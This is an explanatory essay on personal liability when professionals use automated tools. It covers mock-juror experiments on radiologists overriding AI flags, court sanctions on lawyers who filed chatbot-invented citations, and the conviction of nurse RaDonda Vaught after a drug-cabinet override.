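The team published the first experiment in *NEJM AI* in May 2025 as *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025). The 1,334 participants were adults living in the United States whose main language was English. Of these, 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed lung cancer. In both stories the patient or the family sued. Participants then answered one yes-or-no question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" The researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

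The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the story. One version did not mention AI. In two versions the AI tool also missed the abnormality, and in the other two it flagged the abnormality. In one of the versions where the tool missed it, participants also learned that 1% of the scans the tool cleared were abnormal. In one of the versions where the tool flagged it, they learned that half of its flags were false alarms. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results.

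| Version of the story | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, 50% error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged an abnormality the radiologist missed, the share of mock jurors siding with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 13 points higher for the cancer than in the version without AI (p = 0.01 and p = 0.04). When the AI also missed the abnormality, the differences from the version without AI were small enough to be chance, so the results do not show comparable protection for the radiologist.

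Telling participants that half the flags were false eliminated the penalty in the bleed case. In the cancer case, disclosing the two error rates lowered the figures by only six or seven points, a drop that could be due to chance with about 136 people in each group.

Bernstein told Garris (2025, *Fault Lines*) that he suspects people think "AI is magic" and that an error rate corrects this. Participants knew that this flag was right, but the radiologist did not. They may also have reasoned that if half of all flags are false, she had some reason to trust her own reading. A 1% error rate makes a tool sound very accurate, so its failure to spot the bleed may have suggested that the bleed was hard to see. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

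### Reading the scan twice

The team's second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the radiologist's routine affected mock jurors' judgments. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. Doctors then gave the patient t-PA, a drug that treats strokes but makes bleeding worse, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

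AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that all 282 participants first read an explanation of the duty of care, which required the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists under the circumstances". In one version of the case, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again with the flag, and reached the same conclusion both times.

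Of the participants who read about the single read, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) for the double read (p = 0.0002). The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). The single-read figure is close to the 72.9% in the first experiment, so the team in effect repeated that result with new participants. The double-read figure is close to the 56.3% for the bleed story without AI, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

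It is unclear why the double read helped, because the radiologist both looked twice and formed an opinion before seeing the flag, and no version of the story separated the two. The team also did not measure accuracy or test a double read in which the AI missed the bleed. The researchers expect a first reading without AI to make radiologists less likely to follow the tool's mistakes, but the patient in the story suffered the same injury either way. A double read could therefore protect radiologists in court without making patients safer.

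### The arithmetic of overriding a flag

Radiologists have to override flags often, because most scans are normal and even an accurate tool produces many false alarms. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) cites a review in which AI tools caught 87% of abnormal chest X-rays and correctly cleared 89% of normal ones. Suppose a radiologist reads 10,000 X-rays and 100 of them are abnormal. At those rates the tool flags 87 of the abnormal X-rays and 1,089 of the normal ones, so about 93% of its flags are false, far more than the 50% that Bernstein's participants read about.

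Suppose the radiologist rightly overrides 1,000 of the false flags but also overrides five of the true ones. (These figures are invented too.)

| What she does with the flags | Patients sent for more tests | Of those, tests that find nothing | Flagged cases she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses her own judgement | 171 | 89 | 5 |
| Follows every flag | 1,176 | 1,089 | 0 |

Only one override in 201 is wrong, but mock jurors judged wrong overrides more harshly than any other mistake. The radiologist can avoid all five misses by following every flag, which sends 1,000 more healthy patients for tests, or 200 unnecessary tests for each extra case found. Patients might accept this if the test is a quick repeat scan and the danger is a brain bleed, but not if the test is an invasive biopsy. Her legal risk pushes her towards more tests in both situations, because the burden of testing falls on others.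 Baird made the same point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, saying that patients suffer anxiety and discomfort and everyone faces higher healthcare costs.

This penalty is a weaker reason to refuse the tool altogether. If the radiologist's legal risk rises in proportion to the jurors' answers in the bleed case, missing a finding that the AI flagged is about 29% riskier for her than missing one without AI. A tool that prevented at least 23% of her misses would leave her no worse off legally, even if it flagged everything she still missed.

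Ben Strong, chief medical officer of the remote scan-reading company Virtual Radiologic (vRad), told Carey in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that the average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim per 100,000 scans, or about every seven years. At that rate, a double read that adds a minute to each scan would take her about 240 extra hours a year, or six working weeks. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* puts the average payment in recent radiology cases at $344,197. Even if double reading prevented one such payment per 100,000 scans, it would save about $3.44 a scan, not counting legal fees. At $250 an hour, the extra minute costs about $4.17. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes the choice as a trade-off that each practice has to settle.

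Strong's company, vRad, has found a cheaper arrangement. Its AI runs only after the radiologist has signed the report, so the tool cannot sway the first reading. If the tool and the report disagree, a second radiologist reviews the scan and can send it back to the first, who decides whether to change the report. In the example above, about one scan in ten would get a second look. Liability led vRad to add this check on its doctors, and it built the programme around five conditions that its malpractice data showed were especially costly to miss.

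### Do radiologists defer to the tool?

The 2023 study by Bernstein and colleagues tested radiologists themselves. Six read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the later sessions they saw results they believed came from AI but that the researchers had invented, including false flags on eight normal X-rays. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had not fully believed the cover story.

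Without AI, the remaining five radiologists recommended unnecessary follow-up for 51.4% of those eight X-rays. When the AI falsely flagged the X-rays, the figure was 80.5% if the radiologists believed the hospital would delete the AI's result and 86.0% if they believed it would stay in the patient's file. The researchers infer that radiologists consider it legally safer to agree with the AI when its advice is on record.

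The evidence for that inference is thin. The 5.5-point gap was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but five radiologists reading eight X-rays make 40 decisions per session, so the gap amounts to about two decisions. The flag had a much larger effect than the record did. Radiologists mostly followed the false flags even when they expected no record, which suggests they trusted the tool more than they feared a lawsuit. They also knew that nobody could sue them over an experiment.

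Some hospitals permanently store AI results with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 review. Deleting the results might make radiologists slightly more willing to disagree with the AI, but it would also destroy evidence that an injured patient could use. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), physicians outside radiology discussed an AI tool that recommends drugs and worried about how a malpractice court would treat its advice. They saw documenting their explanations to patients as added protection.

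Experience in Britain suggests that the worry can fade. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* evaluated a chest X-ray tool in the National Health Service (NHS). Before the tool arrived, the radiologists interviewed named liability as their main ethical and legal concern. Some were wary of disagreeing with the tool at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. They pointed out that they could see the patient's history and earlier images, while the software saw only one X-ray. British radiologists also have less to fear than American ones, because a state scheme pays NHS claims and judges rather than juries decide them.

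### From a vignette to a verdict

Both experiments were much simpler than a trial. Participants read a short account and answered one question, without hearing from the expert witnesses who tell a real jury what a competent radiologist would have done. They also did not deliberate, and deliberation could enlarge the effect. If 56.3% of people side with the patient, a randomly chosen jury of twelve has a 56% chance of starting with at least seven members on the patient's side. At 72.9%, the chance is 92%. However, the initial majority does not always win, and a good defence expert could change many jurors' minds.

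The closest test of expert opinion comes from Germany, where courts appoint independent doctors whose views often decide a case. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an American experiment from 2020. That experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), was based on the chemotherapy example from the four-outcome legal analysis. The 2026 study's final sample, recruited in 2023 and 2024, contained 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. Each participant rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable a doctor's choice of dose was, knowing that it had harmed the patient.

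When a doctor prescribed a nonstandard dose, the Americans gave a rating of 5.16 if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.74 if it had recommended the standard one. The dose departed from standard care in both cases, so the gap reflects the AI's advice. German doctors responded the same way, which suggests that medical training does not remove the effect. German laypeople rated the two cases almost the same.

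Overriding the tool did not always count against the doctor. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, all three groups judged a doctor who refused it about as reasonable as one who accepted it. A radiologist cannot rely on this result, because an AI flag points to a disease she is expected to find rather than proposing an unusual treatment. The differences in ratings were also modest, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants on the whole found even the lowest-rated choice reasonable.

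Bernstein's participants could blame only the radiologist, not the hospital that chose the tool or the company that made it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans considered two scenarios involving generative AI and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the organisation that deployed the system and the AI itself. A third gave the AI some of the blame. After learning that it could not legally bear any, they often moved that share to the user or the victim. The scenarios may not resemble a hospital, but the result fits a finding by Johns Hopkins researchers, reported by Bettelheim, that people consistently hold doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

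Real verdicts are unlikely to settle these questions soon, because most malpractice cases end in private settlements and the rest can take years. The team used invented cases for this reason. Settlements depend partly on what lawyers expect a jury to do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the second experiment, told Penn State that hospitals could use such findings when deciding whether to settle a case, buy an AI product or direct doctors to follow a particular routine. The experiments could therefore affect patients' care and radiologists' work before any real jury has judged a radiologist for overriding an AI flag.

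## Lawyers who filed citations invented by AI

In the legal profession, by contrast, judges have already ruled on hundreds of lawyers who relied on AI in court papers. Chatbots sometimes hallucinate, producing convincing text about things that do not exist, such as a precedent in a legal brief that no court ever set.

Court filings are a cleaner test of personal sanctions than medicine or engineering. They are not safety-critical systems, although a client can lose her liberty or custody of a child because of a bad one. A named person signs every filing and has often chosen the AI tool herself. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, and opposing counsel has a strong motive to do so. Judges usually announce penalties in public. People who represent themselves provide a comparison group, because they use the same chatbots but have no licence to lose.

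### Mata v. Avianca

Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* is the main public record of court filings with citations invented by AI. Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at HEC Paris, describes the best-known case in full. In 2023 two New York lawyers were opposing an airline's request to dismiss their client's injury claim. Their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

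On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named as an author of a fake opinion. He found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided learning the truth and then misled the court. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his statement in the ruling that a fake opinion "is not 'existing law'".

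Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. This requirement is less strict than the one for an engineer's seal, because a lawyer may sign a brief drafted entirely by a junior colleague or a program, as long as she has checked it.

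The case made news around the world. The programmer Simon Willison guessed that the story would "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, but later called that guess naive (Willison, 2025).

### From 116 cases to 2,334

Charlotin began the database in April 2025. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. In May 2025 it held 116 cases from around the world. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December. By 10 October 2026 it was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States. The newest figure, 2,334, comes from Robert's interview with Charlotin, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

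Most of these cases do not involve lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted the American entries by type of party. Langham (2026) had made a similar count for the Maryland bar association in July, in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*.

| American cases in the database | Lawyers | People representing themselves |
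|---|---|---|
| Decided in 2025 | 208 | 308 |
| Decided in 2026, up to 27 July | 256 | 405 |
| All years, up to 12 October 2026 | 587 | 885 |

Lawyers appeared in only 4 American cases in 2023 and 14 in 2024. Their share of the total has since stayed at about 40%.

People without lawyers are heavily over-represented in the database. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that they brought 16.9% of federal civil cases after the release of ChatGPT, up from 11.3% before. If the database covered only federal civil cases, it would have roughly seven times as many entries per case for people without a lawyer as for people with one. Fear of losing a licence could explain part of that gap, but so could legal training and access to paid databases. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) similarly attributed 64 of 100 entries to people representing themselves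 and 18 to lawyers, but warned that this does not show how often each group makes the mistake.

The quarterly number of cases worldwide seems to have started falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Part of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. In October, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), his database held 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026. The other 939 were from earlier years, about a third more than the 712 known in late December 2025.

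The American figures don't show lawyers improving faster than people with no licence to lose. Lawyers accounted for about 42% of the 252 cases that Charlotin added between the July and October counts, a slightly larger share than before. If heavier penalties had caused the fall, the lawyers' share should have shrunk.

### Heavier penalties, mostly for lying

Courts have become much harsher since 2023, although a suspension came early.

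| Date | Court | Penalty | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Federal court, New York (*Mata*) | $5,000 | Filed invented copies of the opinions |
| November 2023 | Disciplinary judge, Colorado | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served | Falsely blamed an intern |
| December 2025 and March 2026 | Federal court, Oregon | $110,204 in total | Deleted the fake cases but kept the claims they supported |
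| April 2026 | Supreme Court of Alabama | $17,200, limits on filing and referral to the bar | Did it again after promising not to |
| May 2026 | Supreme Court of Georgia | Six-month suspension of a prosecutor from that court | Led to the trial judge's order being set aside |
| June 2026 | Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court for two lawyers | Did not disclose the use of AI when correcting the errors |
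| November 2026 | Supreme Court of Ohio | Indefinite suspension | Misled a court and neglected other clients |

The Ohio case is the most serious, but AI was a small part of it, and the court might well have suspended the lawyer even if she had never used AI. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a complaint covering five client matters. The Cleveland lawyer had cited four invented cases in a suit against the city. When a federal judge asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, and she admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her at a hearing. The judge fined her $7,500. She also owed $625,000 to a couple who had won a malpractice suit against her over a roof dispute.

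These cases are also exceptional. Vaquill found that only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a payment of more than a dollar, and the median was $3,000. These payments include orders to cover the other side's legal fees. In the database, 116 entries are marked as involving a professional sanction. Many of the rest ended in a warning, an admonishment or an order to explain.

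Several courts have said that a lawyer's response to being caught affects the penalty. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. The Ninth Circuit said much the same in June. In Ontario, a tribunal suspended a lawyer who had lied about using ChatGPT. Mach (2026) reports in *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license* that this may be the first Canadian suspension partly over AI.

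Courts should reward honesty, but doing so means that the heaviest penalties do little to punish lawyers for failing to check citations. A lawyer who skips the check and apologises as soon as somebody notices can hope for a warning. Even the median payment of $3,000 is only ten hours' work for a lawyer who charges $300 an hour, and the chance that nobody will notice reduces the threat further. Embarrassment may deter lawyers more than the money does, because news sites and Charlotin's database publish the cases.

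The individual lawyer who signs the filing usually takes the blame, and the vendor of the AI tool pays nothing. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had written rules on AI and had trained over 200 of its staff. The court did not penalise the firm, but it made the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, pay $2,500 himself. Using a specialist tool is not a defence either. In April 2026 a lawyer told the Sixth Circuit that he had used CoCounsel, a research assistant sold by the owner of the Westlaw legal database. The court replied that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers.

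### Who gets caught

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, looked up the size of the lawyers' firms, which the database does not record. Her paper, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 that involved lawyers or paralegals. Some cases involved more than one firm, so she counted 129 firms and government offices. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only 11 firms had more than 25 lawyers, and two of those, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than 1,000.

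The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 cases identified the tool, with ChatGPT appearing in 18 and Westlaw's AI tools in 6. ChatGPT was also the most frequently named tool in Vaquill's larger count a year later, though between 30 and 40 entries named a product sold to lawyers.

The typical case Pfefferkorn found is a small plaintiffs' practice using ChatGPT. But her figures do not show that small firms are more careless, because most American law firms are small. To show that, she would need to know how many court filings come from firms of each size, and how many of those involve AI.

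Her explanation is still plausible. Small practices have heavy workloads and little support staff, and AI seems to offer both time and help. The lawyers in *Mata* turned to ChatGPT partly because their research subscription was too limited. Lack of time is also a common excuse in court, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026).

### What the count can and cannot show

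Lawyers' use of AI grew quickly over the same period. The American Bar Association's technology survey found that 11% of lawyers used AI tools in 2023 and 30% in 2024. Hicks cites a Law360 survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students whom firms hire for a summer, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Wider use leads to more mistakes even if each lawyer is as careful as before.

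Growth in the number of users cannot explain the whole increase. If 30% of lawyers used AI in 2024, the number of users could at most have roughly tripled, yet American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 to 207 in a year, nearly fifteenfold. Lawyers may have begun to use AI for riskier tasks. Detection also improved as judges and opposing lawyers learned to look for fake citations. Charlotin began collecting cases only in 2025, and publicity then brought him more referrals.

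Other mistakes never reach the database. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the public sees only the cases in which somebody got caught and the court reported it. According to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstated law. These are harder to spot than a case that does not exist, which may partly explain the recent fall in the count.

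Nobody has measured how many AI-assisted filings contain an invented citation. The closest evidence is a test of the tools, in which Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.2% for a model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors are independent, an unchecked brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of including at least one false citation at the 1.2% rate and a 74% chance at the 6.6% rate.

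American courts had caught lawyers in only 361 cases in 2026 by mid-October. About 633,000 federal civil cases were pending in 2025, according to Liu and colleagues' *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*. If lawyers were routinely filing unchecked AI research, opponents should have found far more than 361 cases. So most lawyers who use AI for research probably check the citations or use a tool that does. Charlotin also doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". The low number doesn't show that sanctions made lawyers careful, because good lawyers looked up their citations long before ChatGPT.

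### Did the sanctions fail?

Some judges think the early penalties were too light. In February 2025 a federal court in Indiana wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Repeat offenders support that view. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that the Alabama lawyer offended again after promising the court that he would not. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case, including one with four cases in 30 days. Sanctions did not deter these lawyers, but judges see only the lawyers whom the threat failed to deter, and no database records those who read about *Mata* and began checking every citation.

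Another possibility is that sanctions changed habits at large firms but not at small practices under time pressure. Pfefferkorn's sample includes few large firms, which fits this explanation, but nobody has shown that large firms changed. Many already had junior lawyers and librarians to check citations, so they may have been careful from the start. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) also notes that prominent firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026.

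Lawyers kept adopting AI as the penalties grew, so personal sanctions have not noticeably slowed its use. The sanctions may have led some lawyers to check its output more, but lawyers' share of the cases involving invented citations has held steady, which suggests that any recent effect is small.

Larger fines also don't address the shortage of time and research access that Pfefferkorn describes, but cheaper checking might. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an AI agent with access to legal databases caught every citation to a nonexistent case, though it was much worse at catching wrong page numbers. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, already offers free tools for checking citations against real court records. A lawyer working alone can use them without an expensive subscription, but she still has to read the cases to make sure they support her argument.

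## The nurse convicted after overriding an automated drug cabinet

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, took the wrong drug from a computerised cabinet and gave it to a patient, who died. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of two felonies. She had no say in choosing the cabinet, whereas lawyers caught with invented citations had usually chosen the AI tool themselves. The cabinet ran ordinary software, not AI, but this is one of the few cases in which American prosecutors have charged a health worker over a mistake made with an automated system.

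### From the order to the alarm

An automated dispensing cabinet is a set of locked, computer-controlled drawers on a hospital ward. Normally a doctor orders a drug, a pharmacist checks the order, and a nurse can then find the drug under the patient's name. An override, meant for emergencies, lets the nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order.

The main public record of the error is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), an inspection report from the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. The patient, 75-year-old Charlene Murphey, was recovering from a brain bleed and waiting for a full-body scan. She told staff she was claustrophobic. Her doctor's order for Versed, a sedative, entered the system at 2:47 p.m. on 26 December, and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later.

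The radiology nurses declined to give the drug because they thought Murphey would need monitoring afterwards. Murphey's own nurse told a technician that monitoring wouldn't be needed, and asked Vaught to go down and give the drug. Vaught was working as a "help-all" nurse, assisting wherever she was needed, and was also training a new colleague.

Vaught could not find Versed under Murphey's name, so she used the override, typed "VE" while talking to the trainee, and chose the first drug on the list. Versed did not appear because the cabinet searched by generic name, which for Versed is midazolam. At 2:59 she took out the drug she had chosen, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, while the patient stays conscious.

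A red box on the screen stated that overrides were for urgent orders, and the vial's red cap was printed with "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". Unlike Versed, vecuronium comes as a powder that a nurse has to mix with liquid. Vaught read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but did not check the name. She put the vial in a bag and labelled it "PET scan, Versed 1-2 mg".

A barcode scan might still have caught the mistake. In wards with scanners, a nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and the computer compares them with the doctor's order. The radiology department had no such system. Vaught injected the drug and left for another task in the emergency department. Technicians could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. A porter found her unresponsive, and staff raised the alarm at 3:29. They restarted her heart, but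 she had severe brain damage and died early the next morning.

### Why nurses used the override

Sources give two accounts of why Vaught could not find a drug that the pharmacist had already approved. According to a case summary by the University of Florida (2022), the order did not appear under Murphey's name, and Vanderbilt's medication safety officer testified that the cabinets had technical problems. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports from court documents that she searched for "VE" without realising that she needed the generic name. Both may be true. The override could get round a delayed order but not the naming problem, because the override search also used generic names.

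Vanderbilt upgraded its electronic health records in 2017, and Vaught said this caused long delays at the cabinets. She told the state nursing board that nurses overrode them every day and could not get even a bag of fluids without doing so. Ethan Gulley, a former colleague and prosecution witness, testified that all the nurses had delays and could use overrides to get around them. Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied this.

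The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a non-profit that collects reports of drug errors, reported in *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022) that nurses had already given Murphey almost two dozen drugs by override. She had been in hospital for only about two days, so this was roughly ten a day, which supports Vaught's account. If the red box appeared each time, nurses had good reason to stop reading it.

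### The arguments at the trial

Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide, which requires proof that she consciously disregarded a serious risk. The district attorney's office said the override was central to that charge, Patient Safety Solutions reported. The prosecution called 16 witnesses and argued that she had ignored warnings on the screen and the vial, abandoned her training and left the patient alone. A nursing expert compared her behaviour to drunk driving. Her own words also counted against her. She had told the nursing board that she became "complacent" and "distracted" at the cabinet and did not double-check the drug, KFF Health News reported.

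Her lawyer, Peter Strianse, argued that flawed procedures at Vanderbilt had made the error possible and that the hospital had sacrificed a "disposable person" to protect its reputation. The defence called only one witness, a nurse educator. ISMP criticised the defence for not calling an expert on human error, who could have explained to jurors why people miss warnings they see every day. In ISMP's view, Vaught was not reckless, because she saw no danger in breaking the rules.

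The hospital's habits explain the override much better than they explain the unread label. Other nurses at Vanderbilt also used overrides, and presumably nearly all of them read the name on the vial. ISMP argues that the mistake was predictable, because before Murphey's death it had received reports of nurses who typed "VE" for Versed and took out vecuronium, and of staff who overlooked the warning on the cap. A predictable mistake can still be negligent, but, as with MCAS, the threat of punishment does little to stop people who don't notice the danger.

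The jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, which requires only that she should have been aware of the risk. It also convicted her of gross neglect of an impaired adult. The verdict does not show how much the override mattered to the jurors.

### What happened to the nurse, the hospital and the maker

Vanderbilt dismissed Vaught eight days after the error. Tennessee's health department at first closed her case without action. It reopened the case only after an anonymous tip led to a criminal investigation and charges, and the nursing board then revoked her licence.

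The nurse faced up to eight years in prison, KFF Health News reported. In May 2022 the judge gave her three years' probation, after which her conviction would be erased if she completed it, according to WPLN, Nashville's public radio station. *A nurse found guilty of negligent homicide is now a sought-after speaker* (Farmer, 2026) reports that she served the three years. She now keeps sheep and gives talks on patient safety. KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient’s Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into a Cautionary Tale* reports that she charges $5,000 to $10,000 per talk and gave more than 20 talks last year, enough to replace her nursing income.

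Vanderbilt was legally required to report the error to state and federal regulators but did not, and it told the medical examiner's office that Murphey had died of natural causes. Its settlement with her family barred them from discussing the death publicly. A state investigator testified that the health department believed the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility". The state imposed no penalty because a department lawyer had advised that it could discipline a hospital only for gross negligence.

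Federal inspectors had more leverage. After their visit in November 2018, the Medicare agency threatened to end Vanderbilt's contract on 9 December unless the hospital corrected the faults, according to *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after fatal medication error* (Becker's Hospital Review). Medicare provided about a fifth of the hospital's revenue, according to the television station WBIR. The agency accepted the hospital's plan of correction on 29 November, according to *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (Nashville Medical News, 2018), so Vanderbilt kept its contract.

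The cabinet's manufacturer is not known to have faced a lawsuit or penalty over the death. Vaught does not fit Elish's moral crumple zone perfectly, because she could have read the label, but she was the only party to the error who was punished.

### How the cabinets and hospitals changed

Most of the repairs dealt with a particular point at which the system had let the error through.

| Weak point in December 2017 | Change | When |
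|---|---|---|
| The override released vecuronium | Vanderbilt took vecuronium off its override list | March 2018 |
| Typing "VE" brought up a paralysing drug | Vanderbilt's staff must type "PARA" to find any paralysing drug | November 2018 |
| The warning on the screen was about urgency | A new warning states that the drug stops breathing and the patient needs a ventilator | November 2018 |
| One nurse could miss the vial's label | Vanderbilt added shrink wrap to the vials and a check by a second nurse | November 2018 |
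| The main warning was on the vial's cap | The Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers for a bold red warning on the front of the vial and carton | 2018 |
| Cabinets accepted two-letter searches | One maker let hospitals require five letters, and the two largest makers, Omnicell and BD, later changed their machines to require more than two | From 2020 |
| Radiology had no barcode scanning | Still pending at Vanderbilt in November 2018, but many hospitals now require it wherever patients receive drugs | By 2026 |

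Vanderbilt left rocuronium, a similar paralysing drug, on the override list because it judged that delay in an emergency was more dangerous than another mix-up.

Longer searches work because they separate similar names. "VE" matches both Versed and vecuronium. "VER" excludes vecuronium but still matches verapamil, a heart drug. "VERSE" matches only Versed, so a cabinet that searches by generic name would show an empty list. The nurse would then have to stop and find out the drug's generic name. Vaught instead saw a plausible list and took the first item.

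The order of events suggests that the prosecution did little to cause these changes. Vanderbilt had taken vecuronium off the override list before anyone outside the hospital was investigating. It scheduled most of its other changes for 27 November 2018, less than three weeks after the federal inspection ended and before prosecutors charged Vaught. The five-letter search came two years before the verdict, and Omnicell and BD were following ISMP's recommendations. Publicity from the criminal case may have helped to persuade the makers and other hospitals, but in 2016, a year before Murphey died, ISMP had published advice on storing paralysing drugs safely.

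The prosecution therefore punished the person who used the machine, while its makers and the hospital that had bought it were the ones able to make it safer. The hospital produced a detailed plan within weeks when its revenue was threatened. Vaught already risked losing her licence and her freedom on the day of the error, but that risk did not make her read the label.

### Kentucky limits criminal charges

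In March 2024 Kentucky became the first state to decriminalise medical errors (Schell, *As the First State to Decriminalize Medical Errors, Kentucky Reinforces the Importance*, 2024). The House passed the bill 94 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0 (LegiScan, *KY HB159*, 2024). The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to immunity from criminal liability for health care providers* (2024) bars prosecutors from charging a health worker over harm caused by care unless the care involved gross negligence or wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct. Patients can still sue. At a hearing, some people worried that the bill would also protect hospital executives, and a sponsor told lawmakers he meant it for staff with "hands on the patient" (WDRB).

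Kentucky's law might not have protected Vaught. In Tennessee, criminal negligence means a gross deviation from ordinary care, and one of her two convictions was for gross neglect. A Kentucky prosecutor with the same evidence could still bring the case by alleging gross negligence. The law probably protects a nurse who makes a single slip better than one who misses several warnings in a row.

### Do nurses report fewer errors?

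Hospitals rely on staff to report their own mistakes so that they can find faults before someone else repeats the error. When a colleague noticed the vial that afternoon, Vaught told Murphey's doctors at once, and she later described each misstep to her employer and to investigators. Judges were more lenient with lawyers who admitted their errors promptly, but prosecutors used Vaught's admissions against her at trial. ISMP predicted that nurses would respond by hiding errors, especially those that harmed nobody and were easy to conceal.

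The evidence that nurses reported fewer errors after the verdict is thin. *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, a qualitative study of nurses and the prosecution, notes that nurses who keep quiet about errors do so mainly because they fear punishment. A qualitative study cannot measure whether reports fell, and no known count compares error reports before and after the verdict.

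Hospitals could use their own records to compare the number of error reports before and after the verdict. Suppose a hospital receives 2,400 reports a year, and the number falls by 10% in the year after the verdict. That drop of 240 would be more than three times the variation of about 70 that chance alone would typically produce. The cause would be harder to identify, because the pandemic disrupted staffing over the same period and nurses in every state heard about the case, leaving no unaffected state for comparison. Fewer reports could also mean fewer errors.

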